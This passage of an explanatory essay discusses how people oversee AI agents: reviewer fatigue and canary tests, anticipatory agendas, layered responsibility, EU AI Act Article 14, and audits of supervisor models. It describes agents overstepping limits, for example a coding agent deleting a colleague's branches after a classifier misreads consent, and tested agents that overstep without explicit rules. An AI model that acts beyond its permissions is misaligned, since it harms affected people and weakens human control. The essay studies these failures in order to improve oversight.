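
Their proposed repairs include these:

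- The agent finishes a logical unit of work before asking for review, and software first checks whatever needs no judgement.
- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they can't anchor on it.
- The organisation plants known errors, called canaries, in the agent's work. A reviewer who misses them takes a break or gets more training.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.
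- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

Anthropic's study was in effect a canary test, and a company could run a similar one on its own staff. With one canary per 100 prompts, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would see about 20 in a working month, which is enough to tell someone who catches 15% of them from someone who catches most. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

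Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

Fixes such as better prompts and regular breaks draw on research in psychology and interface design, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well they work with agents. Even if these fixes raised the testers' catch rate from 13.6% to 50%, people would still catch far fewer of the same commands than the classifier.

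Repairing human oversight can include machine supervision. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include automated checks and "guardian agents" that watch for signs of fatigue. A gate that reduces 720 prompts to 3 also saves attention for the cases that need it. But the gate doesn't solve the problem of lost practice and may make it worse, because a programmer who sees only three cases may be well rested and still not know the code well enough to judge them.

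### People before and after the action

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that better prompts can't solve the whole problem, because there is little point in having an agent if a person has to check every action. They propose that people do much of their oversight before the agent starts and after it has acted.

The main example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It handles dozens of messages an hour and declines some requests for meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern, but a person checking one refusal at a time would miss it, and so would a machine gate that worked the same way.

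Before the agent starts, the leader writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh (such as her duty to supervise students), and the conditions under which it must hand a case back to her. Afterwards, she looks for patterns across many decisions and revises the agenda. She might, for example, tell the agent to ask before it declines the same student twice. The agent still hands back some cases while it is working, so this method supplements live supervision.

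Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the software. It must be able to represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. Its records must be readable, because justifications are useless for oversight if there are too many for a person to read. Changes to the agenda must take effect quickly, without retraining the model each time. They doubt that current systems meet these requirements and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses that depend on them.

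Public documentation gives some support for this doubt. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents, and counted how many clearly described each kind of control:

| What the source clearly describes | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what it does | 37 |
| Where someone or something can stop it | 6 |
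| An independent check of its work | 4 |
| How to undo or repair its actions | 2 |
| How affected people can challenge them | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so more typical documentation may be worse. Developers may also have controls they don't publish. Still, when an agent cancels someone's booking by mistake, a detailed log is of little use to that person unless they can see it or ask someone to correct the mistake.

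Anticipatory oversight can also become a formality. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could write an agenda and hold regular reviews without changing anything the agent does. The reviews also have the same problem of volume as live approval, because someone has to group hundreds of decisions by who made the request to notice the refused students. In practice, another machine would probably do this, and people would then have to check its work.

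### Who answers for a failure

A classifier that lets a harmful deletion through can't pay compensation or lose its job. In *Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, Dodig-Crnkovic separates responsibility for a task from moral blame. An autonomous system can be given a task, and logs can show whether it did the task properly. But she argues that the system isn't a moral agent, so moral and legal responsibility must stay with people and institutions, even when events move too fast for anyone to step in.

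She divides responsibility into layers. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches. The agent deletes a colleague's unfinished work from the shared server, and the classifier allows it because it takes the vague request as consent. The layers then raise different questions:

| Layer | Who or what holds it | Questions after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developers of the agent and classifier | Did they know that the classifier often misreads consent? What did they do about it? |
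| Operational | The programmer and the team running the agent | Why was the request vague? Did the agent need access to other people's branches? |
| Institutional | The employer and regulators | Were there backups? Had anyone set a rule against such deletions? |
| Functional | The agent and the classifier | Which system proposed the deletion, which allowed it, and on what information? |

Dodig-Crnkovic adds a behavioural layer of responsibility for people who design or deploy systems that shape habits. If constant prompts from a developer's system have taught programmers to click "approve" without reading, the developer may be partly responsible for that habit.

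One objection is that so many layers let everyone escape blame. The developer can blame the vague request, the programmer can blame the classifier, and the employer can blame both. Dodig-Crnkovic recognises this danger, known as the problem of many hands, and suggests recording in advance who is responsible for what. Such a record is useful only if it names particular people and they have the power to do the job.

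Baum and colleagues go further and reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up. In their view, the programmer and the developer can each be fully answerable for the same deletion, meaning that each owes the colleague an explanation even if neither was at fault. Either may be blamed if their explanation doesn't show that they acted reasonably or had a good excuse.

What went wrong affects who has most to explain:

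- If the programmer never told the agent to delete only their own branches, the instructions were incomplete, and the programmer has to explain why.
- If the programmer did give that instruction, but the software lost it when condensing a long conversation, the developer must answer for the loss.
- If the agent still had the instruction and broke it, the developer must explain why neither the agent's training nor the classifier prevented this.
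- If the logs showed the same mistake a week earlier, whoever was supposed to read them must answer too.

This is a good reply to the objection about blame, because one person's explanation no longer excuses another from giving one. But it doesn't determine who pays for the lost work. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made civil claims over AI easier to handle, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that no successor is planned. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person in charge of one or more agents, and leave open how it would apply when several people share oversight or when agents negotiate with one another.

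### What EU law requires of people

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used for listed purposes, such as determining access to education. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks university applicants could be high-risk, but one that tidies up code probably would not be.

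The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design a high-risk system so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
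- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to competent, trained people with enough authority.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed purposes now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. By October, of the standards for high-risk systems, only the one on quality management had been published. The draft standard on human oversight was still in development.

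Suppose a university uses an agent to rank applicants and a second model to check every ranking. The second model might catch more mistakes than an admissions officer, but it can't satisfy Article 14 by itself because it isn't a natural person. It can still help the university comply. *Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls where appropriate for built-in limits that a system can't override. A machine gate could enforce such limits, but the recital also requires the system to respond to its human operator.

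The admissions officer doesn't have to approve every ranking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that they be present. Baum and Laux therefore treat the overseer as on the loop, but add that they must be genuinely prepared to intervene. An officer who is allowed to overrule any ranking but never has time to read one would probably not meet that standard.

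The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second model can't replace either person. Adding human oversight also doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox.

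It is unclear how well these rules will work for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that the type of oversight must vary from case to case, and that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents does this as Article 14 requires. Baum and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent before and after it acts is compatible with the article, as long as people can still intervene. Nobody can test that reading in court until the article applies.

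### The tasks that stay with people

People still have to write the specification, because only the programmer or the employer can decide whose branches an agent may delete or which risks are acceptable. Time spent on the specification may prevent more harm than the same time spent on prompts. The agents that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested stopped overstepping when they were given explicit rules.

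Machines also pass some cases up to people. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking a person for a decision before actions that are important and hard to reverse, when the system is very uncertain, or when the action affects someone other than the user. The person needs enough time and information to decide, and an agent that runs overnight needs either someone on call or a safe way to wait.

Auditing the supervisor means checking what it allowed as well as what it blocked. Suppose one of the 713 requests that OpenAI's reviewer approved was harmful. A random sample of 100 approvals would have only a 14% chance of including it. Auditors can improve their chances by concentrating on the riskiest approvals and by planting known bad actions to see whether the reviewer catches them.

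Finally, somebody must be able to stop the whole network, including its supervisors. Stopping one machine at a time may not work. If an engineer shuts down a faulty copy of a program that Kubernetes manages, the controller starts another to replace it. To stop the program, the engineer has to set the target number of copies to zero.
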